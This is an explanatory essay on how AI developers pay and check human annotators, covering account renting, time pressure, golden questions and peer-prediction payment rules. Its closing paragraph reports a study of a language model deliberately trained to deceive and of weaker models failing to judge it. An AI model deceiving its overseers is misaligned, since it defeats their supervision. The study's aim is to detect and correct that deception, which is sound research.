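Checking someone's degree is useful only if that person does the work. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* is based on undercover reporting in Facebook and WhatsApp groups that trade verified accounts on Outlier and similar platforms, including Prolific. Outlier sets pay by the country where a worker is registered, so a European or American account is worth far more than an Indian one. The account's owner passes the identity check with real documents. Someone in a poorer country then does the tasks through a residential proxy, which makes their internet connection appear to come from a home elsewhere, and the two split the money.

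The reporters posed as a Romanian account owner and offered workers 40% of the account's earnings. One Kenyan who replied said that a Canadian owner already gave him 50%. The reporters also tried to buy an account that supposedly paid $35 an hour. The seller took $70, then another $30 for a "fraud extension", then demanded $50 more and never handed over the account. Even at the full $150, a working account would pay for itself in under five hours, so a ban is a weak deterrent for anyone who can buy a replacement at that price.

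The size of this trade is unclear because much of the evidence comes from sellers, who have reason to exaggerate. One seller claimed to prepare ten fake accounts for work each day. Business Insider's *AI training is booming* identified at least 100 Facebook groups offering real and fake accounts, and Meta removed about 40 of them.

People who rent accounts may still do good work. Remotasks operated on a large scale in Kenya until it shut down there in March 2024, so many Kenyans have experience as annotators. One of them told AlgorithmWatch that keeping a foreign account required good work, because poor work led to suspensions. Country bans may have pushed some capable people to work under other people's names, where Scale can't connect them with their own records. But even a careful substitute can't fully meet the client's needs if the client wanted a Canadian's opinion or a particular person's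 expertise.

Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that it verifies every contributor's identity and monitors for suspicious behaviour in real time. The monitoring matters more here, because an identity check at sign-up can't show who is using the account a month later. It may be working, since a Kenyan who ran a team of workers complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts, and he couldn't work out how it had recognised them.

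### Too little time to be careful

Many annotators say that the terms of the job make good work difficult. Fortune (2023) quotes a rater for Bard who complained about "getting flagged by a type of AI telling us not to take our time". Google denied that its system automatically flagged raters who exceeded their time targets, and said that its contractor, Appen, was responsible for performance reviews. The raters interviewed for *How thousands of ‘overworked, underpaid’ humans train Google’s AI to seem smart* (Bansal, 2025) complained of overwork, low pay and tasks outside their expertise. Even conscientious raters give uninformed ratings when they have to judge an unfamiliar subject with no time to look anything up.

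Shrinking time limits can also push real experts towards chatbots. Dzieza describes a retail specialist who worked for Mercor, a competitor of Scale, writing requests that an AI model would fail. Mercor cut her target time per task from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. She switched off the monitoring software and asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to make her request harder, then asked another chatbot whether the result sounded machine-written. A worker who still needed eight hours but was paid for only three and a half would earn 44% of the advertised hourly rate, though some reduction may have been fair because people get faster with practice.

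Others did some work unpaid. A television producer turned off the clock while he read instructions, because he had seen colleagues disappear after admitting that they had gone over the target time. The software timed his work to the second, but Mercor couldn't tell from this whether he needed the extra time to do the job properly.

Low pay is another common complaint. In November 2025, Mercor ended a project that paid $21 an hour and offered the workers a similar one at $16, according to Ngo (2025), in *World’s youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts*. Mercor said the new project would give them steadier work, but workers told Dzieza it was exactly the same job. If the workers are right, comparing error rates before and after the change would be a decent test of whether a pay cut makes annotation worse, though only Mercor or its client could run it.

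In AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, contractors for Outlier and its competitors report reduced pay for overtime and wage theft. In Business Insider's *Pay cuts, poaching, and pivoting*, Scale's annotators report pay cuts and unpaid onboarding after the Meta deal. By contrast, Scale AI's *Scale and Remotasks* cites an anonymous survey of more than 5,000 Remotasks workers in which nearly 75% rated their satisfaction at four or five out of five. Neither the workers' accounts nor the survey shows how a typical worker fares, because people with grievances are more likely to talk to a reporter and people who have quit in disgust are less likely to answer a company survey.

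Landymore links the Bulba spam to Scale's reliance on badly paid gig workers. That explanation doesn't fit the project very well, because a former contributor told Blum that people "made so much money", and a deadline too short for careful fact-checking doesn't explain why someone would type gibberish. The more likely causes are that Scale didn't verify credentials and paid people whether or not their work was good. Scale chose both policies, although the people who submitted nonsense are responsible for doing so. Raising pay without checking credentials would probably have brought Bulba Experts more spam. Bad terms are a better explanation for the cheating by the retail specialist, who had the right expertise but turned to a chatbot as her time ran short. Giving her back her eight hours might have been enough to stop it.

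### Cheating among verified experts

Since Bulba Experts, vendors have emphasized credentials more. Scale advertises more than 700,000 contributors with degrees, and Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. Mercor interviews applicants on camera with an AI program, runs background checks and monitors workers' computers. Like its competitors, it forbids workers to use AI, because clients are paying for human expertise. Employees at these companies still told Dzieza that they constantly struggled to screen out AI-written work.

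Vendors don't always use the expertise they recruit. Scale has signed up specialists in medicine, physics and economics, supposedly to refine advanced AI. But Down (2026) found in *Porn, dog poo and social media snaps* that Scale had paid tens of thousands of people for work such as combing through Instagram accounts and transcribing pornography soundtracks.

Mercor's checks have also failed in ways unrelated to chatbots. Forbes' *Mercor’s 23-Year-Old Billionaire Founders Grapple With Employee Fraud And North Korean Infiltration* (2026) reports that Mercor employees suspected North Korean operatives had used stolen credentials to get past its identity checks. It also reports that the manager of Mercor's work for Anthropic recruited his father and brother as "experts" and sent them hundreds of thousands of dollars in bonuses. Mercor fired him for embezzlement, recovered the money and said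 the fraud had cost its customers nothing.

A former employee gave Gazetteer SF a more complicated account, reported in *New troubles at Mercor*. The project required PhD-level computer science expertise, and the manager had his father do most of the work because his father was the only such expert he knew. Mercor's payroll system couldn't make daily payments, so the manager often paid contractors through Venmo, a payment app, and recorded the money as bonuses. The former employee called this an open secret among early staff, though Mercor says its founders didn't know. Even if the father was competent, Anthropic was paying for a pool of independent experts and, on this account, got mostly one man's work. The arrangement came to light because Mercor had paid the contractors more than it billed Anthropic, not because anyone had noticed a problem in the data.

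## Bonuses tied to questions with known answers

A payer who gets careless work can raise the rate for everyone or add a bonus for good work. Researchers compared the two approaches on Mechanical Turk years before chatbots could do the tasks, so the results show how people respond to pay when they have to do the work themselves.

Mason and Watts (2009) paid workers a fixed sum for each task, such as putting images in order or finding words among jumbled letters, and let them do as many as they liked. Workers on higher rates did more tasks, but their work was no better. Workers at every rate said afterwards that fair pay would be more than they had received, so the better-paid workers didn't feel overpaid. Yin, Chen and Sun (2013), in *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets*, find the result unsurprising because a worker paid by the task does best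 by putting minimal effort into each one and moving on.

Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, tested bonuses on four tasks. Each task paid 50 cents, and some workers could earn another dollar for good work.

| Task | Condition for the $1 bonus | Effect of the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Finding 20 planted typos in an article | Find 75% of the typos that other workers found | 1.3 more typos found |
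| Judging whether 20 pairs of images were identical | 80% right | More right answers than under any other scheme |
| Transcribing handwriting | 90% of words right | No clear effect (95% right without a bonus) |
| Transcribing heavily accented speech | 80%, 85% or 90% of words right | No clear effect (75% right without a bonus) |

The bonus improved the work on tasks where people who spent longer did better. Proofreaders found another 0.42 typos for each extra minute, but extra time didn't help with the accented speech. Ho and colleagues suggest that workers had reached the limit of their ability on that task, because they had plenty of room to improve but didn't. They advise payers to run a small pilot at a flat rate and see whether slower workers do better before offering a bonus. A bonus is similarly unlikely to help annotators answer chemistry questions if they don't know the subject.

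Unlike Mason and Watts, Ho and colleagues found that a flat raise also improved quality. Proofreaders guaranteed the extra dollar found 1.3 more typos, as did those who had to earn it. But workers with the flat raise earned $1.50 each, while those on the bonus scheme earned $0.97 on average, so each additional typo cost about 77 cents with the raise and 36 cents with the bonus.

A flat raise probably worked because pay still depended on the quality of the work. Workers on Mechanical Turk knew that a payer could reject bad work, so they had more to lose when the pay was higher. When Ho and colleagues guaranteed payment to anyone who found a single typo, workers without a bonus found 1.5 fewer typos. Each worker could also do the proofreading task only once, so they couldn't use the time for more tasks, as Mason and Watts's workers could. Annotators on a platform such as Outlier can often take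 one task after another, so they are probably closer to Mason and Watts's workers.

The size of the bonus sometimes mattered. In proofreading, a five-cent bonus had little or no effect, while an extra dollar led workers to find about 1.4 more typos. Yin and colleagues offered 4, 8, 16 or 32 cents on top of one cent of base pay and found no difference in quality, perhaps because even four cents was large next to the base pay. Cutting a bonus, however, made work worse. In a task that asked workers to find five differences between two pictures, people whose bonus dropped from 32 cents to 4 did worse on the second pair of pictures than on the first. Their change in score was 0.62 differences worse than that of people offered 4 cents both times. This partly supports the annotators who say that pay cuts lead to worse work, though the sums were tiny and the whole job took minutes.

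All these schemes needed a way to score the work. As *Pay Rates and Subject Performance in Social Science Experiments* points out, the studies in which pay affected quality used tasks with objectively right answers. Ho and colleagues could count typos because they had planted them. A buyer of preference comparisons can do something similar by mixing ordinary questions with golden questions, whose right answers the buyer already knows.

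### A model of hidden effort

Liu and colleagues treat this arrangement as a two-player game. The company offers a contract, and the annotator then chooses a level of commitment, θ, between 0 and 1. The company can base pay only on the answers, which are noisy evidence of θ.

They model a preference comparison in two ways. One is the mix of careful answers and coin flips described earlier, where θ is the chance that the annotator treats a given comparison carefully. If a share *p* of careful people would prefer answer A, the annotator picks A with probability

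θ·*p* + (1 − θ)/2

The other is a version of the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for turning scores into the odds that one item beats another. Each answer has a quality score *r*, and the annotator picks A over B with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−θ(*r*_A − *r*_B)))

At θ = 1 this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, and at θ = 0 both options are equally likely to be chosen. In between, θ acts like an inverse temperature, so choices become more random as θ decreases.

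The two models describe different kinds of carelessness. If a fully committed annotator would pick the better of two answers 99.75% of the time, an annotator with θ = 0.5 picks it about 75% of the time under the coin-flip model, but 95% under Bradley–Terry. The coin-flip annotator answers half of the questions without reading them, while the Bradley–Terry annotator resembles someone who skims them all and catches the obvious differences.

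The annotator's payoff is *G*(*w*) − *E*(θ), where *w* is the payment, *G*(*w*) is how much the annotator values it, and *E*(θ) is the burden of the effort. Liu and colleagues assume that annotators dislike risk and so value a guaranteed $10 more than a 50% chance of $20. They also assume that each increase in effort is no easier than the last, so going from 95% commitment to 96% is at least as hard as going from 50% to 51%. The company's payoff is the value of the data at θ minus *w*.

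The company estimates θ as the value that makes the annotator's answers to the golden questions most likely, and adds a bonus to the base payment if the estimate is high enough. Under the coin-flip model, an annotator gets an average share (1 + θ)/2 right on two-choice questions whose answers are certain, so the estimate is twice the share of right answers, minus one. Someone who gets eight out of ten right has an estimated commitment of 0.6.

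### A ten-question test

Suppose a company hides ten such questions in a batch of work and pays the bonus for eight or more right answers. Someone who guesses at random passes 5.5% of the time, and someone who is 90% accurate passes 93% of the time. The test is much less effective at screening out people in between. An annotator who is careful half the time and flips a coin otherwise gets 75% right and passes slightly more than half the time.

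| Golden questions | Pass mark | Random answers | 75% accurate | 90% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 5.5% | 53% | 93% |
| 20 | 16 | 0.6% | 41% | 96% |
| 40 | 32 | 0.01% | 30% | 98% |
| 100 | 80 | under 0.0000001% | 15% | 99.9% |

Ten questions are enough to stop most random answerers from getting the bonus. Longer tests mainly catch half-careful annotators, whose pass rate falls slowly as questions are added. With 100 questions, 15% of them still pass.

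A longer test also makes a given bonus more effective. Suppose an annotator would need $5 more to work at 90% accuracy than to click at random. With ten questions, careful work raises the chance of a bonus by 87.5 percentage points, so the bonus must be at least $5.71 to make care worthwhile for someone who weighs only these two options and doesn't mind risk. With forty questions, $5.08 is enough. The company saves 63 cents on the bonus but pays for 30 more answers that it already knew. If each answer costs more than about two cents, the longer test isn't worth it for this purpose alone.

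### Why the payer's loss shrinks slowly

Liu and colleagues compare the company's payoff with an ideal in which it can see θ directly. The payoff falls short of the ideal because annotators dislike risk. A careful annotator might still miss the bonus through bad luck and wants to be compensated for that risk, so the company's loss depends on how often annotators fail when they work as hard as it wants.

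This chance would fall exponentially as the test got longer if annotators always worked equally hard, but they adjust their effort to the test. Suppose an annotator eases off and their accuracy drops from 90% to 87%. Their chance of a bonus falls from 93% to 87% on the ten-question test, but only from 99.9% to 98.3% on the hundred-question test. Luck matters less on a long test, so an annotator whose accuracy is comfortably above the pass mark can ease off with little risk of losing the bonus. The company can raise the pass mark to prevent this, but careful annotators are then close enough to it to fail by chance again.

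In the simplest case that Liu and colleagues work through, the expected gain from a little more effort is

*W* · √(*n*/2π) · e^(−*n*(θ − τ)²/2)

where *W* is the bonus, *n* the number of golden questions and τ (tau) the pass mark. This is a bell curve centred on the pass mark, and it becomes taller and narrower as *n* grows. The annotator stops at the point where the gain no longer covers the additional effort, which is above the pass mark by roughly √(log *n*/*n*). Chance typically moves the estimate of θ by about 1/√*n*, so the annotator's safety margin is only about √(log *n*) times the typical error. The probability of an error larger than this margin is around 1/√(*n* log *n*), and the company's loss shrinks at the same rate. Going from 100 questions to 400 cuts it by slightly more than half.

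Paying in proportion to the score does better by this measure. The loss shrinks at a rate of 1/*n*, so using four times as many questions cuts it to a quarter. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper by four of the same authors, proves that no payment rule can beat that rate. A pass mark still gives the company clearer control over how hard annotators will work. The rates apply to large tests and leave out constants, so a company can't use them to work out how many questions it needs. As a practical guide, Liu and colleagues suggest a few tens of golden questions, or up to a hundred.

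### The trial on Prolific

Liu and colleagues use their model to derive two rules for golden questions. The answers should be certain, because otherwise a company can't tell a careless annotator from one with an unusual opinion. The questions should also look like the rest of the work, or annotators will save their effort for the golden questions.

To find questions with known answers in a large dataset, they run a reward model over it and take the comparisons where the model is most confident about which answer people would prefer. In most of the six preference datasets they checked, the model's choice matched the recorded label more than 90% of the time in the most confident tenth of cases.

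They then recruited 90 annotators on Prolific. Each saw nine prompts and picked the safer of two answers to each. Two of the nine were golden questions, and anyone who got both right earned a bonus worth half the base payment. For 45 annotators, the golden questions were the two comparisons on which the reward model was most certain. The other 45 saw the same two comparisons with an added instruction to select a particular answer, as in survey attention checks.

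The researchers judged the annotators by their accuracy on the other seven questions. With the real golden questions, annotators who passed got 92.2% right and those who failed got 81.1%. With the instructed checks, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%. The real golden questions therefore separated good annotators from worse ones more clearly, with an accuracy gap of about 11 percentage points compared with seven for the instructed checks.

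This is weak evidence that golden questions are better. With 45 people in each group and seven scored questions per person, a four-point difference could easily be chance. The comparison was also unfair to the instructed checks, because one of them told annotators to select an answer that explained how to make an ex-partner feel bad on social media. Annotators who followed the main instruction to pick the safer answer would have failed that check.

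The trial also doesn't show that the bonus made anyone more careful, because every annotator could earn one. The test wasn't very demanding either, since someone guessing at random would get two questions right a quarter of the time. Ho and colleagues' experiments are better evidence that a bonus can increase effort, though on different tasks. To find out whether it does so for preference comparisons, researchers would need to give some annotators the same golden questions without a bonus.

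Choosing the questions with the most certain answers also makes skimming very hard to detect under Liu and colleagues' own Bradley–Terry model. Both golden questions had an estimated preference probability above 99.99%, so even a half-committed annotator (θ = 0.5) would get each of them right at least 99% of the time. Slightly harder questions would work better. If fully committed annotators get each question right 95% of the time, they pass the ten-question test 99% of the time, while half-committed ones pass 72% of the time.

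### Asking the same question twice

A company can also have an expert check some of the annotator's ordinary answers, but *How Humans Help LLMs* shows why this works badly for preferences. Suppose 60% of careful people prefer answer A, and the expert also has a 60% chance of preferring it. A careful annotator then agrees with the expert 52% of the time, and one who answers at random agrees 50% of the time. On three of the four datasets the researchers examined, even an ideal expert would need to check roughly 100 to 500 answers to judge one annotator reliably. For an annotator who produces 1,000 answers a week, that is 10% to 50% of a week's work, so the company might as well pay the expert to do the annotation.

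Their alternative is to show annotators some of the same comparisons twice and see whether they give the same answer. The chance that the two answers match is

1/2 + θ(1 − δ)/2

where δ (delta) allows for careful people who change their minds. If δ is 0.1, a fully committed annotator matches 95% of the time, one with θ = 0.8 matches 86% of the time, and a coin-flipper 50%. These figures don't depend on how contested the questions are, provided that careful people stick to their opinions. The company needs no expert and no answer key, and it can pay a bonus to annotators who match often enough.

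The weakness of this check is that it assumes careless annotators choose at random each time. An annotator can be perfectly consistent without reading either answer, by always picking the longer one or by pasting every comparison into a chatbot that gives stable answers. Changing the order of the two answers catches people who always click on the left, but not people who use either of these methods. The check is useful for measuring whether annotators have a stable rule for choosing, but it doesn't show whether they exercised judgement.

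### Chatbots, answer keys and contested questions

Chatbots can already answer many golden questions, and Liu and colleagues' method makes this worse by selecting the comparisons that are easiest for a reward model. Golden questions written by people are somewhat less vulnerable, but current models can usually answer questions whose answers nobody disputes. A company could look for questions that experts agree on and models get wrong, but it would have to replace them as the models improved.

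Annotators can also share the answers. Suppose a company has 50 golden questions and shows ten of them to each annotator, along with 90 ordinary comparisons from a very large dataset. Two annotators who compare notes will have about two golden questions in common and almost no ordinary ones, so any question they share is probably golden. If 20 annotators pool their notes, they can expect to identify about 93% of the golden questions. With a stock of 1,000 golden questions, they would identify fewer than 2%. Liu and colleagues warn that a small stock leaves the test open to this kind of attack, and mention an earlier proposal to generate golden questions automatically from data that people have already labelled. A large stock is cheap if a reward model picks the questions, but chatbots answer those questions best. Questions that experts write and check are harder for chatbots to answer, but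 they are expensive, so the company is likely to reuse them, which gives annotators more chances to share the answers.

Many of the judgements that AI developers most need from people have no certain answer. For example, one ordinary prompt in the Prolific trial came from someone who wanted to shame a political opponent in a debate. One answer suggested quoting the opponent's past words, and the other suggested using little-known facts to embarrass them. Most people may find the first answer safer, but a sensible person could disagree.

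A company that uses questions like this as golden questions punishes honest disagreement. Suppose 60% of careful people would agree with the company's answer to each question. On a ten-question test with a pass mark of eight, a careful annotator with typical opinions would pass only 17% of the time. Annotators who want the bonus will learn to guess what the company thinks, and the company will mistake those guesses for the annotators' own opinions.

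Leaving contested questions out of the test avoids this, but it weakens the incentive to think about them. An annotator who recognises a close call knows that it won't count towards the bonus, and close calls usually take longer to answer than easy questions. Repeating questions gives annotators some reason to answer close calls consistently. Peer prediction scores annotators against one another to try to reward careful answers without an answer key.

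## Paying annotators for agreeing when no answer is known

Golden questions can't check contested judgements, which AI developers buy in large numbers. *Spot Check Equivalence* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that Meta spent more than $25 million collecting human preferences between model answers for Llama 2 alone. Even when no answer is certain, the labels of two annotators who have both read a reply should match more often than chance. Peer prediction tries to use this above-chance agreement to set pay.

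The simplest scheme pays annotators each time their labels match, and it works badly when one label is much more common than the other, as is usual in safety work. Suppose 5% of a chatbot's replies are harmful and annotators are 90% accurate. Two careful annotators working independently agree on 82% of the replies, but someone who labels everything "safe" without reading agrees with a careful annotator on 86%. An annotator therefore earns more by not reading, even when everyone else is careful. If all the annotators stop reading and label everything "safe", they always agree, and the company doesn't learn of any harmful replies.

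### Subtracting the agreement that chance would produce

Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced peer prediction in 2005. It pays people according to how well their reports predict someone else's, but the payer has to know in advance how reports are correlated. Drazen Prelec's "Bayesian truth serum" (2004) doesn't require that knowledge. People give their own answer and forecast everyone else's, and their pay depends on both. The method's guarantee holds only when a very large number of people answer each question, whereas an annotation job may collect two to five labels per item.

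Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, got around both problems by using the fact that annotators label many items. Their rule, in its simplest form, has three steps:

1. Pick a task that two annotators both did, and add a point if their labels match.
2. Pick two other tasks, one done by each annotator, and subtract a point if those labels match.
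3. Repeat for the other shared tasks and pay in proportion to the total.

The annotators must not know which tasks they share. On average, the score is the rate at which their labels match on the same task minus the rate at which their labels match on different tasks. The second rate measures how often their labels would match by chance, given how often each annotator uses each label.

Suppose the labels "safe" and "unsafe" are equally common, and two independent annotators are each 80% accurate. They are both right on 64% of shared tasks and both wrong on 4%, so they agree on 68%. Their labels for different tasks match half the time, so the score is 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18.

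| What the two annotators do | Agree on the same task | Agree on different tasks | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both work, each 80% accurate | 68% | 50% | 0.18 |
| Both always answer "safe" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| One works, the other always answers "safe" | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Both flip coins | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Both paste the task into the same model | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that an annotator does best by working hard and reporting honestly if everyone else does. They also proved that no other stable pattern of behaviour pays anyone more, even if annotators differ in ability. An annotator can score minus one on a task, so a payer would add the score to base pay.

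More generally, if the annotators' accuracies are *p* and *q*, and a share *h* of the items is unsafe, the expected score is

2(2*p* − 1)(2*q* − 1)*h*(1 − *h*)

An annotator who works on half the tasks and guesses on the rest therefore earns half the score, so there is no pass mark after which they can stop trying. But the score shrinks when one label is rare. If only 5% of items are unsafe, the two annotators in the example score 0.034, about a fifth of what they scored before. Chance variation in the score stays about the same, so the company would need more than 25 times as many shared tasks to tell a worker from a guesser equally well. A company looking for rare harms would do better to pick out suspicious items first and have people label a more balanced set.

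The rule also needs changing when there are more than two labels. If annotators grade harm from one to five, a colleague's "one" makes a "two" more likely as well, and two annotators can raise their pay by agreeing to write "one" whenever they would have written either grade. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, checked for this problem in 325,523 grades that students on online courses gave one another's work. The original rule was safe for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none of those with four or five.

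Their solution is to count two labels as matching whenever they turn up together on the same task more often than chance predicts:

Δ(*i*, *j*) = P(*i* and *j* on the same task) − P(*i*)·P(*j*)

If Δ is positive, the pair counts as a match. A "one" and a "two" then match, so annotators gain nothing by merging them. Under this rule, called correlated agreement, no strategy pays more than honest reporting, and ignoring the task always pays less. The payer can estimate Δ from the annotators' own labels if there are enough of them.

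### When both annotators ask the same chatbot

All these proofs assume that an annotator who makes no effort learns nothing that varies from task to task. That assumption fails when annotators use chatbots. Two annotators who paste every task into the same model get identical labels, and if those labels are balanced, the pair scores 0.50. At $1 a point, they get 50 cents a task, while the two who do the work get 18 cents.

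The model's answers don't have to be good. Two annotators would also score 0.50 if they both marked a reply "unsafe" whenever it had an odd number of words. But they would have to arrange this, which protects the payer if, as Dasgupta and Ghosh assume, annotators don't know who their partners are. Strangers who use the same popular chatbot can give matching answers without arranging anything.

Whether pasting a model's answers pays better than working depends on how accurate the model is and how many other annotators paste too. Suppose the model is only 70% accurate, worse than the human annotators, and its mistakes are unrelated to theirs. The first annotator to use it loses money, scoring 0.12 against honest colleagues instead of 0.18. Once about 14% of annotators use it, pasting and working pay the same, and above that pasting pays more, even before counting the time saved. Studies of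 crowd workers have found rates of AI use both above and below 14%. If the model is 85% accurate, even the first annotator to use it earns more than by working.

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose a fix in which the payer also runs a language model on the tasks, sorts them by the model's label, and applies correlated agreement within each group. Among the tasks the model labels "safe", two people who pasted its answers both said "safe" every time. They agree as often on different tasks as on the same one, so they score zero. Honest annotators still score above zero because they sometimes agree that the model is wrong. With the 85% accurate model, the honest pair's score falls from 0.18 to about 0.09.

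This rule rewards what people know beyond what the model knows, which is what anyone paying human annotators should want. But people have less to add as models improve, so the reward shrinks. If the model is 95% accurate, the honest pair scores only 0.03. Zhang and colleagues warn that once models clearly surpass people at a task, agreement among the people may reflect shared mistakes, which their rule would pay for.

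To protect against every possible way of cheating, the payer's labels would have to account for all the correlation between the cheaters' labels, and between those labels and the truth. Zhang and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4, and found that this condition failed. Even after they accounted for one answer from a model, two other answers from the same model remained correlated. When the payer and the cheaters used the same model, the data did meet a weaker condition, that people agree with one another more than models agree with people or with other models. That is enough to deter annotators who, on each task, either do the work or paste a chatbot's answer, but not someone who does the work, looks at the chatbot's answer and blends the two. If the payer doesn't know which model the cheaters use, Zhang and colleagues suggest computing the score against several models and keeping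 the lowest.

The researchers tested the rule on two existing datasets. In one, five MTurk workers had each judged whether social media comments were hateful, offensive or toxic, with 3,459 comments in total. The other had 10,461 preference comparisons by Prolific annotators. The researchers replaced up to a fifth of the annotators with simulated ones who copied GPT-4, and others with simulated ones who guessed or nearly always gave the most common label. The table shows the probability that a randomly chosen original annotator outscores a randomly chosen cheater, where 0.5 is chance.

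| Task | Plain agreement | Correlated agreement | Zhang and colleagues' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful comments | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Offensive comments | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Toxic comments | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Preference comparisons | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

The new rule helped a lot with the preferences but barely with the comments. It was also steadier. In the worst tenth of runs on the preference data, ordinary correlated agreement scored 0.43 or lower, so it tended to rank the cheaters above the people. The equivalent figure for the new rule was 0.77.

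I would not read 0.85 as good enough to dock anyone's pay, though.

An honest annotator would still rank below a cheater about one time in seven. The models are also old, and current ones are probably harder to tell from people. The cheaters were simulated and no one's pay depended on the score, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether real annotators would stop pasting.

### Paying for preference comparisons

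Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule treats tasks as interchangeable, but preference comparisons are linked, because someone who prefers answer A to B, and B to C, will probably prefer A to C. *Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) bases a payment rule on those links.

Suppose an annotator says that answer A is better than answer B. The payer takes a third answer, C, and checks how one colleague compared it with B and another compared it with A. The annotator earns two points if the colleagues preferred A to C and C to B, loses two if they preferred B to C and C to A, and otherwise scores zero. Each annotator needs to judge only one pair, but the payer may have to collect up to six times as many comparisons to have the ones it needs.

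An annotator then does best by reporting honestly when the others do, and honest reporting pays more than if everyone used the same uninformative strategy. The proof requires preferences to be consistent, meaning that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A beats C even more often. It also requires annotators to be similar enough that it doesn't matter who judges which pair.

Chen and colleagues tested the rule by calculating payments from existing data, without paying anyone. They first used rankings of ten kinds of sushi by 249 Japanese women, whom they chose for their similar age and background to fit the assumption of similarity. More than 75% of the women would have earned a positive amount with their real rankings, compared with about half if everyone had answered at random. A version for social networks, which rewards people for agreeing with friends more than with strangers,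 gave similar results on data about which artists 1,892 users of the music site Last.fm listened to.

The sushi rule has the same weakness when annotators use chatbots. Annotators who follow a shared ranking 80% of the time average 0.24 points per comparison, but they average 0.67 if they all copy the same chatbot and it ranks answers consistently.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption that annotators are similar may fail on polarised subjects such as politics. This matters for safety work, where developers often want to hear from people who see a harm that others miss. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, if a fifth of annotators hold the opposite view from the rest on every item, an honest member of that minority scores about −0.11 on average. They would earn more by flipping a coin, and still more by submitting their guess of the majority's answer.

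### The case for spot checks

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, raised a general objection to paying for agreement. In their example, students who grade one another's essays can agree by grading on length or grammatical mistakes, which they can see at a glance. They proved that no rule based only on the reports, and designed without knowing how those reports are distributed, can guarantee that honest work pays best. For any such rule, there are situations in which everyone would be better off using the shortcut.

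Gao and colleagues recommend having a trusted reviewer check a random share of the tasks, paying for agreement with the reviewer on those, and paying a flat amount for the rest. They proved that adding any peer-prediction rule they knew of to the unchecked tasks would not let the payer check fewer tasks.

The earlier example, with two balanced labels and $1 a point, shows why. Suppose careful work costs an annotator 6 cents a task. Scored against a reviewer who is always right, a careful annotator averages 0.30 points a task, and one who counts words averages zero. If the company pays a flat rate for unchecked tasks, it has to check 20% of tasks to make care worthwhile. If it instead uses Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule on unchecked tasks, annotators who all count words earn 50 cents on each one. The company then has to check about 61% of tasks before annotators are better off all working honestly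 than all counting words. With spot checks and flat pay, an annotator's incentive to be careful also doesn't depend on what the others do.

Gao and colleagues report that a grading system of this type worked well over three years in a large university class. In some experiments with peer prediction, people reported truthfully, but in another they settled on uninformative answers that paid well. Shnayder and colleagues point out that one of the encouraging studies offered many possible answers, which made it harder for people to coordinate on the same one.

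Spot checks also have limits. If annotators use a chatbot that is 85% accurate, they average 0.35 when scored against the reviewer, more than the 0.30 for careful people, so no amount of checking will make them do the work themselves. Gao and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that an annotator who expects a check prefers to make the effort. Liu, Wang and colleagues showed that for contested preferences, comparing annotators with an expert usually takes too many checks to be practical.

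In defence of peer prediction, Shnayder and colleagues accept that shortcuts are a problem, but show that correlated agreement withstands them if the intended judgement scores higher than any shortcut could. The worked example doesn't meet this condition, because the intended judgement scores 0.18 and the shortcut scores 0.50. Zhang and colleagues' rule works better when the payer can guess the shortcut and reproduce it, which is easier if the shortcut is using a chatbot than if it is a habit such as judging essays by length.

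Xu and colleagues challenge this comparison. Gao and colleagues tried to minimise the number of checks and treated the rewards as free, which makes sense for grades but not for wages. Xu and colleagues instead ask how much a payer must spend to get a given level of effort, and they express each rule's performance as the share of tasks a reviewer would have to check to do as well. They simulated 50 workers with error rates taken from a real MTurk job and paid them according to how many others they outscored. At a moderate level of effort, correlated agreement did slightly worse than checking 50% of the tasks, so it would save a lot of money if reviewers are expensive.

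However, the simulated workers always report what they see, so none of them copies a chatbot or agrees with the others to answer "safe". In this simulation, plain agreement did better than checking 60% of the tasks, even though anyone can game plain agreement by always giving the same label. The result is useful for a payer whose annotators might be lazy but wouldn't game the rule, but it doesn't address Gao and colleagues' main complaint.

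### Use in practice

None of these papers describes a large annotation programme that pays people by peer prediction. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), which examines how developers gather human feedback for training, mentions validating annotations by checking agreement between annotators or agreement with the designers' own labels. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) discusses peer prediction as an older idea that could help with paying for human feedback. It would be hard to persuade annotators to accept peer prediction, because their pay would depend on strangers' answers and a careful day's work could score badly through bad luck.

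For now, it seems sensible for a company to pay annotators a flat rate and use Zhang and colleagues' score only to send reviewers to those who score lowest. Reviewers would then spend less time on good work, and an honest annotator with unusual opinions would have their work reviewed rather than lose pay. Gao and colleagues suggest that using annotators' reports to decide what to check might catch shared shortcuts more efficiently. The company should still check some annotators at random, because people who use a model it hasn't thought of may score well.

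Researchers have also begun to apply peer prediction to the models themselves. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) describes a method in which several models answer a question, and an answer scores well if reading it helps a separate, possibly much weaker model predict the other answers. Retraining an 8-billion-parameter model that had been trained to deceive on these scores restored most of its lost truthfulness, even though the scoring model had only 135 million parameters. Models that judged answers directly did worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was five to twenty times their size.

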